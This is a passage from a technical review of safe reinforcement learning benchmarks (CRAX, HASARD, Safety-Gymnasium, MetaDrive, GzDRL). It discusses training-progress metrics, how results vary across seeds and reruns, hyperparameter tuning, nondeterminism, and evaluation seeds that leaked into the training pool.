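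The number of parallel copies may also differ, but the description of the test doesn't give it. With CRAX's usual 2,048 copies, 2 million steps would come to only 977 per copy, less than one full episode, and the reward would have levelled off before any copy had taken 500 steps. Tomilin and colleagues may well have used fewer copies, but anyone repeating the test would need to know how many.

### What agreement on one task can show

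The matching final scores are weaker evidence than they seem that the suites behave alike. A working version of PPO-Lagrangian should end up with a cost near 25 in almost any simulator. The reward depends mainly on forward speed, and the speed limit is the same in both suites, so any agent that learns to run steadily just below the limit will earn a similar amount. Learning time is more sensitive to the physics and the code, and it differs by nearly a factor of two between the suites.

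The test rules out some serious mistakes, such as a speed limit in the wrong units or a cost that never reaches the learner. Tomilin and colleagues reasonably call it a sanity check. It can't validate Point Goal, where the agent has to sense hazards, steer around them and cope with a new layout. Even for Velocity, it covers only one robot and one method over 2 million steps, while CRAX's main results use 500 million. The two suites could still rank eight methods differently.

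A stronger test would be to train an Ant policy in one suite and run it in the other, without further training and with actions processed the same way. If the reward and cost stayed about the same, the physics would be close enough for that policy, and the difference in training time would more likely come from the learning code. Training in both simulators with the same learning code would then test that explanation directly.

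### Harder tasks or exact copies

Tomilin and colleagues made the tasks harder to keep the suite challenging, since faster simulation allows much longer training. This is reasonable because constrained methods already meet the cost limit in most cases on Safety-Gymnasium's Velocity tasks, which leaves a better method little room to show an improvement in cost.

The other choice is to copy the old tasks onto the new hardware. The *mjx-safety-gym* package does this for OpenAI's Safety Gym, again with MJX, according to its PyPI page. So far it offers only the task of driving to a goal. If a copy is faithful, researchers can compare a new method with years of published scores and tell whether a surprising result comes from the method or the task.

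Old scores also depend on the training code, though, and CRAX makes them quick to replace. At 13 minutes a run, ten seeds of one method on Reacher Reach take a little over two hours, so a researcher with a suitable GPU can rerun the older methods instead of quoting their published scores. A researcher without one relies more on those scores and is worse off if a suite makes them unusable.

Even a faithful copy would need occasional checking. MuJoCo's current documentation describes a newer GPU version, MJX-Warp, which removes major bottlenecks in handling contacts. Moving a suite to it would probably change some scores, for the same reason that MJX and ordinary MuJoCo may simulate the same footfall differently. It would be most useful to keep one level of each task as close as possible to the original and make the other levels harder. The Ant task nearly does this already, apart from its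 longer episodes.

### How quickly, and at what cost along the way

Final scores don't reveal how an agent got there, so Tomilin and colleagues add two measurements taken over the whole of training. Reward efficiency is the average reward during training, divided by the best final reward that any constrained method achieved on the task:

$$\mathrm{RewEff}=\frac{1}{\hat R^{*}\,(T_1-T_0)}\int_{T_0}^{T_1}\hat R(t)\,dt .$$

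Here R̂(t) is the return per episode after t training steps, T₀ and T₁ mark the start and end of training, and R̂\* is the best final return. An agent whose return rises steadily from zero to R̂\* over the whole of training scores 0.5. If it rises steadily to that level in the first tenth of training and stays there, it scores 0.95. The measure is relative, since adding a method with a higher final return lowers the other methods' scores. The method with the best final return can still score 0.5, as the first agent does, so Tomilin and colleagues' statement that the best method on each task is pinned near 1 is true only of its final return.

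Cumulative violation does a similar job for cost. It averages the amount by which the cost per episode, Ĉ(t), exceeds the budget, and divides by the budget:

$$\mathrm{CumViol}=\frac{1}{d\,(T_1-T_0)}\int_{T_0}^{T_1}\max\big(\hat C(t)-d,\,0\big)\,dt .$$

Unlike Safety Gym's cost rate, this measure distinguishes a steady cost of 20 from one that alternates between 0 and 40. With a budget of 25, the first scores 0 and the second 0.3. But longer training still reduces the effect of early harm on the score. The Point robot in the earlier example, which spent its first million training steps at four times the budget, also scores 0.3 after ten million steps, and another ten million steps within budget would halve that.

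Tomilin and colleagues computed reward efficiency and cumulative violation for four methods at Level 1. P3O had the highest average reward efficiency, at 0.59, against 0.51 for PPO-Lagrangian and 0.48 for PPO-PID, which damps swings in the penalty weight. But P3O also had the highest cumulative violation on every task except Point Circle. On Humanoid Velocity, its average overshoot was larger than the entire budget. If every episode ran to its full 2,000 steps, 500 million steps would make 250,000 episodes, with a total excess cost of more than 6 million. The usual results table doesn't show this excess, because P3O's final cost on that task was 19.3, well within the limit.

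PPO-Lagrangian and PPO-PID finished with similar scores on many Level 1 tasks, but wherever either violated the budget, PPO-PID violated it less, as its designers intended. The difference might not matter to someone who trains only in a simulator, but it would matter a great deal for a robot that learns in a real building.

A score of zero violations can also be misleading. No method had any violations on Humanoid Height or Walker Pathway, but the Level 1 limit on these tasks is too loose to test how methods handle it.

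### HASARD and learning from images

CRAX agents normally receive readings from motion and distance sensors. They can also be trained on small camera images, but on five of the eight tasks no method learned a useful policy that way. On the other three, every method earned less reward from images than from sensors.

An earlier suite, *HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025), concentrates on this problem with six tasks built on the engine of the video game Doom. The agent sees only a 90-degree first-person view. In Precipice Plunge, it has to climb down a cave and loses health if it falls too far at once. In Armament Burden, it collects weapons and brings them back to a delivery zone. Heavier weapons earn more reward, but carrying too many adds cost and slows the agent down.

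Here the levels add new rules as well as changing numerical settings. For example, the third level of Armament Burden adds acid pits and worthless decoys. In Collateral Damage, where the agent must fire rockets at moving enemies without hitting bystanders, five settings change at each level, including the speed of the enemies and the number of bystanders. These changes make the tasks more varied, but when a method's score falls from one level to the next, nobody can tell which change caused it.

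HASARD also has a human reference score, averaged over ten episodes per task. On the easiest level of Armament Burden, the human player scored 18.6 and PPO-PID scored 9.0, and the human's cost was lower. Some of the gap arises because none of the methods learned to drop everything the agent is carrying, which helps when a heavy weapon lies far from the delivery zone.

Appendix E of the paper compares HASARD with Safety-Gymnasium and argues that Safety-Gymnasium's many environments are less varied than one would expect from their number. In all the Velocity tasks a robot has to move forwards, and the navigation tasks share one basic objective. Even the camera-based tasks mostly add obstacles, which stand still or move along fixed paths. HASARD has creatures that wander at random and makes more use of height.

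This criticism is reasonable if the aim is to test many skills. But changing only the robot while keeping the task the same is also useful, as the contrast between Point and Doggo in Safety Gym showed.

The appendix also compares speed. Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy trained PPO-Lagrangian for two hours in each suite on the same hardware. HASARD processed 53,985 frames per second, even though its agent learned from images. Safety-Gymnasium, whose agent did not, processed 180 when run through OmniSafe with default settings. Much of this 300-fold gap seems to have come from the default settings, because the later CRAX measurements, on the same model of CPU, reached between 3,000 and 20,000 steps per second in Safety-Gymnasium by running many copies at once. Those figures may leave out the time spent learning, however. HASARD also repeats each action for four frames, so if its count includes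 the repeats, the agent made about 13,500 decisions per second.

HASARD and CRAX share a lead author, a training length of 500 million steps and several methods, so comparing them is a small test of whether a ranking transfers. In HASARD, PPO-PID consistently met the cost limits and did best most often, and HASARD calls it arguably the most effective method. In CRAX, PPO-PID had the highest reward among the safe methods in only one of 24 combinations of task and level, while P3O had it in eight. The suites differ in their observations, actions, networks and budgets, any of which could explain the change. PPO-PID still met CRAX's cost limit in 79 per cent of cases, against 71 for P3O, so a researcher who chose it for a robot because of HASARD's Doom results would have a fairly safe method, but usually not the one with the highest reward.

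## Repeated runs: how far results move with seeds, reruns and tuning

The ranking of two methods can change within a single suite when they are retrained. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained one method ten times with identical settings, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group, and the two learning curves differed significantly. If one group had been labelled the new method and the other the baseline, the difference would have looked like an improvement. However, ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, so a single split shows that this can happen but not how often.

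### Averages and intervals from a few runs

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues recommended interquartile means and bootstrap intervals for studies that can afford only a few runs. A small example shows how both work. Suppose eight runs of one method finish with these costs per episode, against a budget of 25:

18, 20, 21, 22, 23, 24, 26, 70

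The ordinary mean is 28, which is over budget. The interquartile mean, which averages only the middle half of the runs, is 22.5.

A bootstrap interval estimates how much an average might change with a new set of runs. A program draws a sample of eight costs at random from the list, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some costs can appear more than once and others not at all. It averages the sample, repeats this 10,000 times and keeps the middle 95 per cent of the averages. For the ordinary mean here, the interval is roughly 21 to 40. About a third of the samples leave out the 70 and average about 22, while samples that include it three times average about 40.

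Dropping extreme runs is riskier for cost than for reward, because a safety researcher most needs to know about the run that finished at 70. This method's interquartile mean is within budget even though a quarter of its runs went over, so the interquartile mean shouldn't be the only cost figure in a paper.

### How many seeds are enough?

CRAX simulates robots fast enough that Tomilin and colleagues could measure how much extra seeds narrow confidence intervals. They trained eight methods on all eight Level 1 tasks with 20 seeds each, 1,280 runs in total, and computed 95 per cent confidence intervals for the final scores from increasing numbers of seeds. Averaged over tasks, methods, reward and cost, half the interval's width was about 90 per cent of the mean with two seeds, 40 per cent with three and 22 per cent with five. At 22 per cent, a mean reward of 100 has an interval from 78 to 122.

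Some of this narrowing would occur with any noisy measurement. The usual interval for a small sample of n runs is

$$\bar x\ \pm\ t_{n-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n},$$

where x̄ is the average, s is the standard deviation between runs and t is a multiplier that grows as the sample shrinks. The factor t/√n is 8.98 for two runs, 2.48 for three, 1.24 for five, 0.72 for ten and 0.47 for 20. It halves between three runs and five, and the measured half-width also fell by nearly half. Tomilin and colleagues describe the gains beyond five seeds as small. By this formula, however, ten seeds give an interval about 40 per cent narrower than five do, which is worth having when two methods are close.

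The half-width also varied widely between tasks. With ten seeds, it was about 5 per cent on Point Goal and Point Circle, but about 30 per cent on Point Push, Spider Lift and Walker Pathway. With two seeds, it reached 382 per cent on Spider Lift. Such percentages can be misleading when the mean is close to zero, as it is for FOCOPS, which earned a reward of only 0.4 on that task.

A narrow interval can also arise by chance. On Reacher Reach and Point Push, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to agree. This is likely whenever a method usually works but occasionally fails completely. If one run in ten fails, the chance of seeing no failures is 73 per cent with three seeds, 35 per cent with ten and 12 per cent with 20. Bootstrapping can't fix this, since it only resamples the existing runs.

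CRAX's own tables contain a striking example. A study of settings includes runs with three seeds, and the main results use ten. Both report Level 1 of Reacher Reach after 500 million steps, apparently with the same standard settings:

| Method | Reward, 3 seeds | Reward, 10 seeds |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 56.8 | 100.2 |
| PPO-PID | 67.9 | 89.4 |
| P3O | 31.4 | 98.6 |
| FOCOPS | 120.7 | 149.4 |
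| PPO-Sauté | 24.8 | 176.6 |

PPO-Sauté has the lowest reward in one column and the highest in the other. All five methods did better in the main results, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap. Some unreported difference in code or settings may have contributed. Someone who had only the three-seed column would choose a different method for this task.

### A noisy cost and a hard budget

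Good methods tend to finish close to the cost budget, so a tiny difference in cost can change whether they count as safe. On Level 1 of Point Goal, FOCOPS had a reward of 37.2 and a cost of 25.1, so CRAX counts it as unsafe. PPO-Lagrangian had a reward of 34.3 and a cost of 24.9, so it counts as the best safe method on the task.

The costs differ by 0.2, but if the typical half-width of 5 per cent on this task applies, each is uncertain by more than 1 in either direction. The verdict on FOCOPS did change in another experiment, where its cost was 24.8 with the same settings, three seeds and 300 million steps.

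These near misses also affect the overall ranking. Tomilin and colleagues award a win to the safe method with the highest reward in each of 24 combinations of task and level. Raising the pass mark for cost from 25 to 25.5 would change the winner in three of them. FOCOPS would take Level 1 of Point Goal from PPO-Lagrangian, and CRPO would take Level 3 of Reacher Reach and Point Circle from FOCOPS. CRPO's cost was 25.3 on Point Circle and 25.0 on Reacher Reach. The 25.0 is counted as unsafe in the summary, presumably because the unrounded cost was slightly above 25. With the higher pass mark, CRPO would go from three wins to five and FOCOPS from six to five.

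Papers could leave the pass mark where it is and report an interval for the cost, computed over training runs, along with the share of runs that met the budget. The method met the budget if the whole interval is below 25 and missed it if the whole interval is above 25. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, and more seeds may settle it.

The share of safe runs is useful to someone who plans to train one agent and deploy it. In the eight-run example, six runs met the budget, so a new run would have roughly a three-in-four chance of doing so. That estimate is rough, because six out of eight is compatible with a true share from about 35 to 97 per cent.

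A method whose expected cost is exactly 25 will meet a limit of 25 about half the time, no matter how many seeds are used. Training with a limit of 23 and testing against 25 would leave room for error but lose some reward. A paper that does this should state both limits, since other methods may have trained with a limit of 25.

### Counting runs, not episodes

Evaluating a trained policy over more episodes gives a better estimate of that policy's cost, but doesn't show how the next training run will turn out. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, separated the two. They trained driving agents with PPO-Lagrangian and a small bonus meant to reward situations that look safe. The bonus came from CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a written description. Their main measure, which they call the catastrophe rate, was the share of episodes with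 a cost above four times the budget.

On the hardest of three settings in the MetaDrive simulator, the bonus lowered the catastrophe rate from 31.6 to 19.4 per cent. Each method had ten training runs, with 50 evaluation episodes per run. If each method's 500 episodes were independent, the confidence interval for the 12.2-point reduction would be about 7 to 18 points. But episodes from the same run share a policy, and plain PPO-Lagrangian's catastrophe rate ranged from 14 to 60 per cent across seeds. Tetteh and Fleming therefore resampled whole runs, which gave a wider interval of 3.2 to 21.8 points.

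They also had a second set of five runs with the same settings as the CLIP agents, originally intended for another experiment. Its catastrophe rate was 27.6 per cent, only 4 points below plain PPO-Lagrangian. They conclude that they can detect the direction of the effect but cannot measure its size precisely, which seems about right. Some of the reduction may come from cars that barely moved. 28.6 per cent of the CLIP agents' episodes had no cost and little return, compared with 5.2 per cent for plain PPO-Lagrangian.

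With only three runs per method, even resampling runs can give too much confidence. On the easiest setting, the bonus raised the catastrophe rate from 14.0 to 32.7 per cent, and the bootstrap interval for the increase was 5.3 to 35.3 points. Because that interval excludes zero, the harm may look better established than it is.

An exact permutation test, which calculates how often a gap this large would appear if the method labels meant nothing, gives a more cautious result. The catastrophe rates were 10, 12 and 20 per cent without the bonus and 20, 28 and 50 per cent with it. Six runs can be split into two labelled groups of three in 20 ways, and two of these give a gap at least this large in the same direction, so p = 0.10. Even perfect separation would give p = 1/20, or 0.05, so a study with three seeds per method can never get below the usual 5 per cent threshold on this test. With five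 runs per method, the smallest possible p-value is 1/252.

### Tuning can matter more than the method

So far, the settings have stayed fixed while the seeds changed. Tomilin and colleagues also varied the settings one at a time, on three tasks with three seeds each. On Point Push, PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-PID and P3O earned the most when the clipping fraction fell from 0.3 to 0.1. Raising the entropy coefficient, which rewards the agent for varying its actions, from 0.005 to 0.02 helped nearly as much, lifting their rewards to between 70 and 75. These are the rewards at the two clipping fractions after 300 million steps, with costs in brackets:

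| Method | Clip 0.3 | Clip 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 25.3 (24.6) | 81.2 (24.9) |
| PPO-PID | 31.4 (25.2) | 81.4 (25.1) |
| P3O | 34.0 (25.3) | 82.1 (25.9) |
| FOCOPS | 50.3 (24.2) | not applicable |

FOCOPS has no clipping fraction. It beats the other three methods when they use a clipping fraction of 0.3, but earns less reward than they do when they use 0.1. The change is too large to be explained by seeds, because PPO-Lagrangian earned 26.6 and 32.1 in two other experiments with a clipping fraction of 0.3. At 0.1, only PPO-Lagrangian keeps its cost below the hard budget of 25, which further complicates the result.

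The value of 0.3 came from Brax, an earlier simulation suite whose default settings suited walking robots with no cost limit. CRAX's main results still use 0.3, so when FOCOPS won on Level 1 of Point Push, it beat three methods that had a poor setting for that task. Researchers who borrow OmniSafe's published defaults for a new problem also risk comparing methods under poor settings.

Tuning the other three but not FOCOPS would also be unfair. Lowering the weight that keeps its new policy close to the old one raised its reward on Point Push from 52.8 to 71.2, this time after 500 million steps, which closes much of the gap to 81. On Point Goal, the lower clip helped PPO-Lagrangian far less, raising its reward from 33.9 to 37.2, just above the 36.8 for FOCOPS.

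Cost was less sensitive than reward. On Point Goal and Point Push, the costs of PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-PID and FOCOPS stayed within about 1.5 of the budget in almost every configuration. For PPO-Sauté, however, changing the discount applied to the remaining safety budget from 0.99 to 0.999 cut cost on Point Goal from 93.6 to 0.2 and reward from 34.6 to −0.6.

Tetteh and Fleming found that changing a baseline's settings could reverse a conclusion about safety. They trained two versions of PPO-Lagrangian on FormulaOne, a Safety-Gymnasium task in which a race car follows a walled track. The first version made ten passes over each batch of experience and started with a penalty weight of zero. Its average evaluation cost was 108.6, where lower is safer. The second made 40 passes and started with a weight of 0.001, and its cost was 10.7. The agents with the CLIP bonus had a cost of 22.1, which is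 about a fifth of the first version's cost but about twice the second's.

The 40-pass version matches the CLIP agents' settings more closely, but it had only two runs, and its seeds differed from those of the ten-pass version. These costs are weak evidence about safe driving, because none of the 20 policies that Tetteh and Fleming checked for progress completed even one of the track's seven stages, and the cars that travelled furthest generally had the highest costs.

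Whether an agent meets its cost budget can also depend on when cost is measured. During training, the 40-pass version had a cost of 20.9 in its final round of 20,000 steps but averaged 41.4 over the last ten rounds. CPO's cost was 23.0 in the final round and averaged 26.5 over the last ten. Both were within the budget of 25 in the final round but above it on the ten-round average.

### When the same seed gives a different result

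Results are expected to change when the seed changes. Sometimes they also change when the seed stays the same, which is called nondeterminism. Running more seeds measures the overall spread in results, but not how much of that spread would remain if the seed were fixed.

*GzDRL* (Haridevan, Kang and Shan, 2026) removes nondeterminism, at least on one machine, from Gazebo, a widely used robot simulator. Usually, the agent and Gazebo exchange messages through separate software called ROS 2. The simulation doesn't wait for the agent, so the physics may advance several steps between an observation and the action based on it, and the number varies. GzDRL runs the agent and the simulator in one process and advances the physics only after the action arrives. Over 100 trials from the same starting state, the robot followed effectively the same path every time with GzDRL, while its paths under ROS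 2 drifted apart.

Haridevan and colleagues trained a simulated drone to hover, using PPO for 500,000 steps. Five runs with the same seed produced identical learning curves, and the saved networks matched exactly at every checkpoint. Five runs with different seeds had an average return of 18.08, with a standard deviation of 1.27, or about 7 per cent of that average.

The runs used separate processes but the same hardware, settings and environment seed. Random changes to the robot's physical properties were switched off. The experiment doesn't show that a different graphics card would give the same network. The hovering task also had no safety cost.

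The five identical runs also show why an exact rerun is little evidence of reliability. Their average return was 18.43 with a standard deviation of zero because they were the same run repeated five times, and a run with another seed could easily score 16 or 20. Exact reruns are most useful for finding bugs, because a researcher can change one line of code and know that any difference came from that line.

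Tiny rounding differences are enough to make two otherwise identical runs diverge. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) can differ in the last digit. A graphics processor may add thousands of numbers in a different order each time. The resulting difference can slightly change an action, so a car that just missed a barrier in one run may touch it in the other. From then on, the two runs learn from different experience.

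Tetteh and Fleming compared five pairs of runs with identical configurations on a version of FormulaOne with fewer barriers near its checkpoints. Returns differed by up to 47 per cent within a pair, and in four pairs one run had more than twice the cost of the other at some point in training. They give no cause for the differences and don't say outright that each pair shared a seed. Their jobs ran on a shared cluster with several models of graphics processor, which could have been enough to cause the differences.

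A second comparison, on the version with more barriers near the checkpoints, definitely used the same five seeds and settings for both sets of runs. These are the costs during training, against a budget of 25:

| Seed | Set A, final round | Set B, final round | Set A, last ten rounds | Set B, last ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 17.8 | 21.4 | 16.1 | 21.6 |
| 123 | 36.4 | 28.2 | 22.4 | 21.6 |
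| 456 | 21.7 | 13.6 | 32.6 | 12.1 |
| 789 | 23.1 | 27.0 | 24.1 | 21.5 |
| 1024 | 13.3 | 10.5 | 17.4 | 12.7 |

Seed 789 met the budget in set A's final round and exceeded it in set B's. Over the last ten rounds, seed 456 had the highest cost in set A and the lowest in set B. A researcher who reran only seed 456 might think the original result was wrong, or that a small change to the code had made the agent much safer. The final-round averages are closer, at 22.4 and 20.1. Tetteh and Fleming sensibly advise trying to reproduce averages and their intervals, not the course of a single run.

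Nondeterminism also weakens comparisons that pair runs by seed. On MetaDrive's hardest setting, nine of the ten seeds had a lower catastrophe rate with the CLIP bonus. But if rerunning a seed can change its result this much, sharing a seed does little to make two runs comparable, and the ten pairs are not well-controlled comparisons.

Pairing is more useful in evaluation, where two finished policies can face the same layouts, so differences in layout difficulty largely cancel out. This only works if the same seed reproduces the same starting conditions. In Bullet-Safety-Gym, Tetteh and Fleming found that requesting the same seed twice produced different starting positions, because the environment had no working way to set the seed. They couldn't pair episodes, so they used 200 per run instead of 50. The catastrophe rates were not detectably different, at 13.2 per cent for plain PPO-Lagrangian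 and 12.7 per cent with the bonus.

In MetaDrive, the seed fixed the road map, but the simulator drew new traffic at every reset and carried some of its state from one episode to the next, so the order of the episodes could affect their scores. Tetteh and Fleming fixed the traffic and started a fresh simulator for every episode. When they repeated five episodes this way, the returns, costs and lengths were identical. They kept the traffic random during training, where variety is useful.

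### Separate seeds for tuning, training and evaluation

Researchers can also overstate an agent's performance by reporting the same runs they used to choose its settings. Suppose a researcher tries ten equally good settings with three seeds each, and each average has a standard error of 10 reward points. The best of the ten will look about 15 points better than it really is. Training the chosen setting again with new seeds removes this bias and takes only a few more runs.

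The bias also favours whichever method got the most tuning. A new method with 50 trial settings has more chances of getting a high average by luck than a baseline with five. Giving both the same number of trials makes the comparison fairer, but each still needs new seeds for the final result. Tomilin and colleagues don't say whether their study of settings shared seeds with their main experiments. This matters less because their main results used the original settings rather than the best ones found in that study.

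Evaluation seeds also need to be separate from training seeds. In a driving simulator, a seed may identify a particular road layout, so an agent tested on layouts from its training set could score very well by memorising when to brake on each road, and still crash on a new one.

Tetteh and Fleming discovered that every test scenario in their MetaDrive evaluation was also in the training pool. They evaluated on seeds 10,000 to 10,049, apparently outside the pool of 10,000 scenarios, but the code divided each seed by the pool size and used the remainder. Seed 10,000 therefore became scenario 0, and seed 10,049 became scenario 49.

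The agents may not have seen many of these 50 scenarios. A million training steps make at least 1,000 episodes, and 1,000 random draws would cover only about a tenth of the pool. Nobody can check, because the training runs didn't record which scenarios they used. With a pool of 100, each scenario would come up about ten times in the same number of episodes, and memorisation would be a much greater concern.

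An earlier evaluation used a pool of 100, random traffic, a reused simulator and 20 episodes per run. In that evaluation, the CLIP bonus seemed to help most on the medium setting, where the catastrophe rate fell from 41.0 to 26.0 per cent, and hardly at all on the hardest. In the final evaluation, the benefit on the medium setting disappeared, and the catastrophe rate clearly fell on the hardest setting instead. The trained policies and the number of runs on the hardest setting had also changed, so the change in evaluation procedure may explain only part of the reversal.

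To test whether an agent can handle new roads, a researcher could train on scenarios 0 to 7,999 and evaluate on 8,000 to 9,999, after checking that the code loads the intended scenarios. Success would show that the agent can drive on unfamiliar roads from the same generator, with the same amount of traffic. A harder test would run agents trained on MetaDrive's easiest setting in its hardest, where the traffic is three and a half times as dense and the map has seven blocks instead of three.
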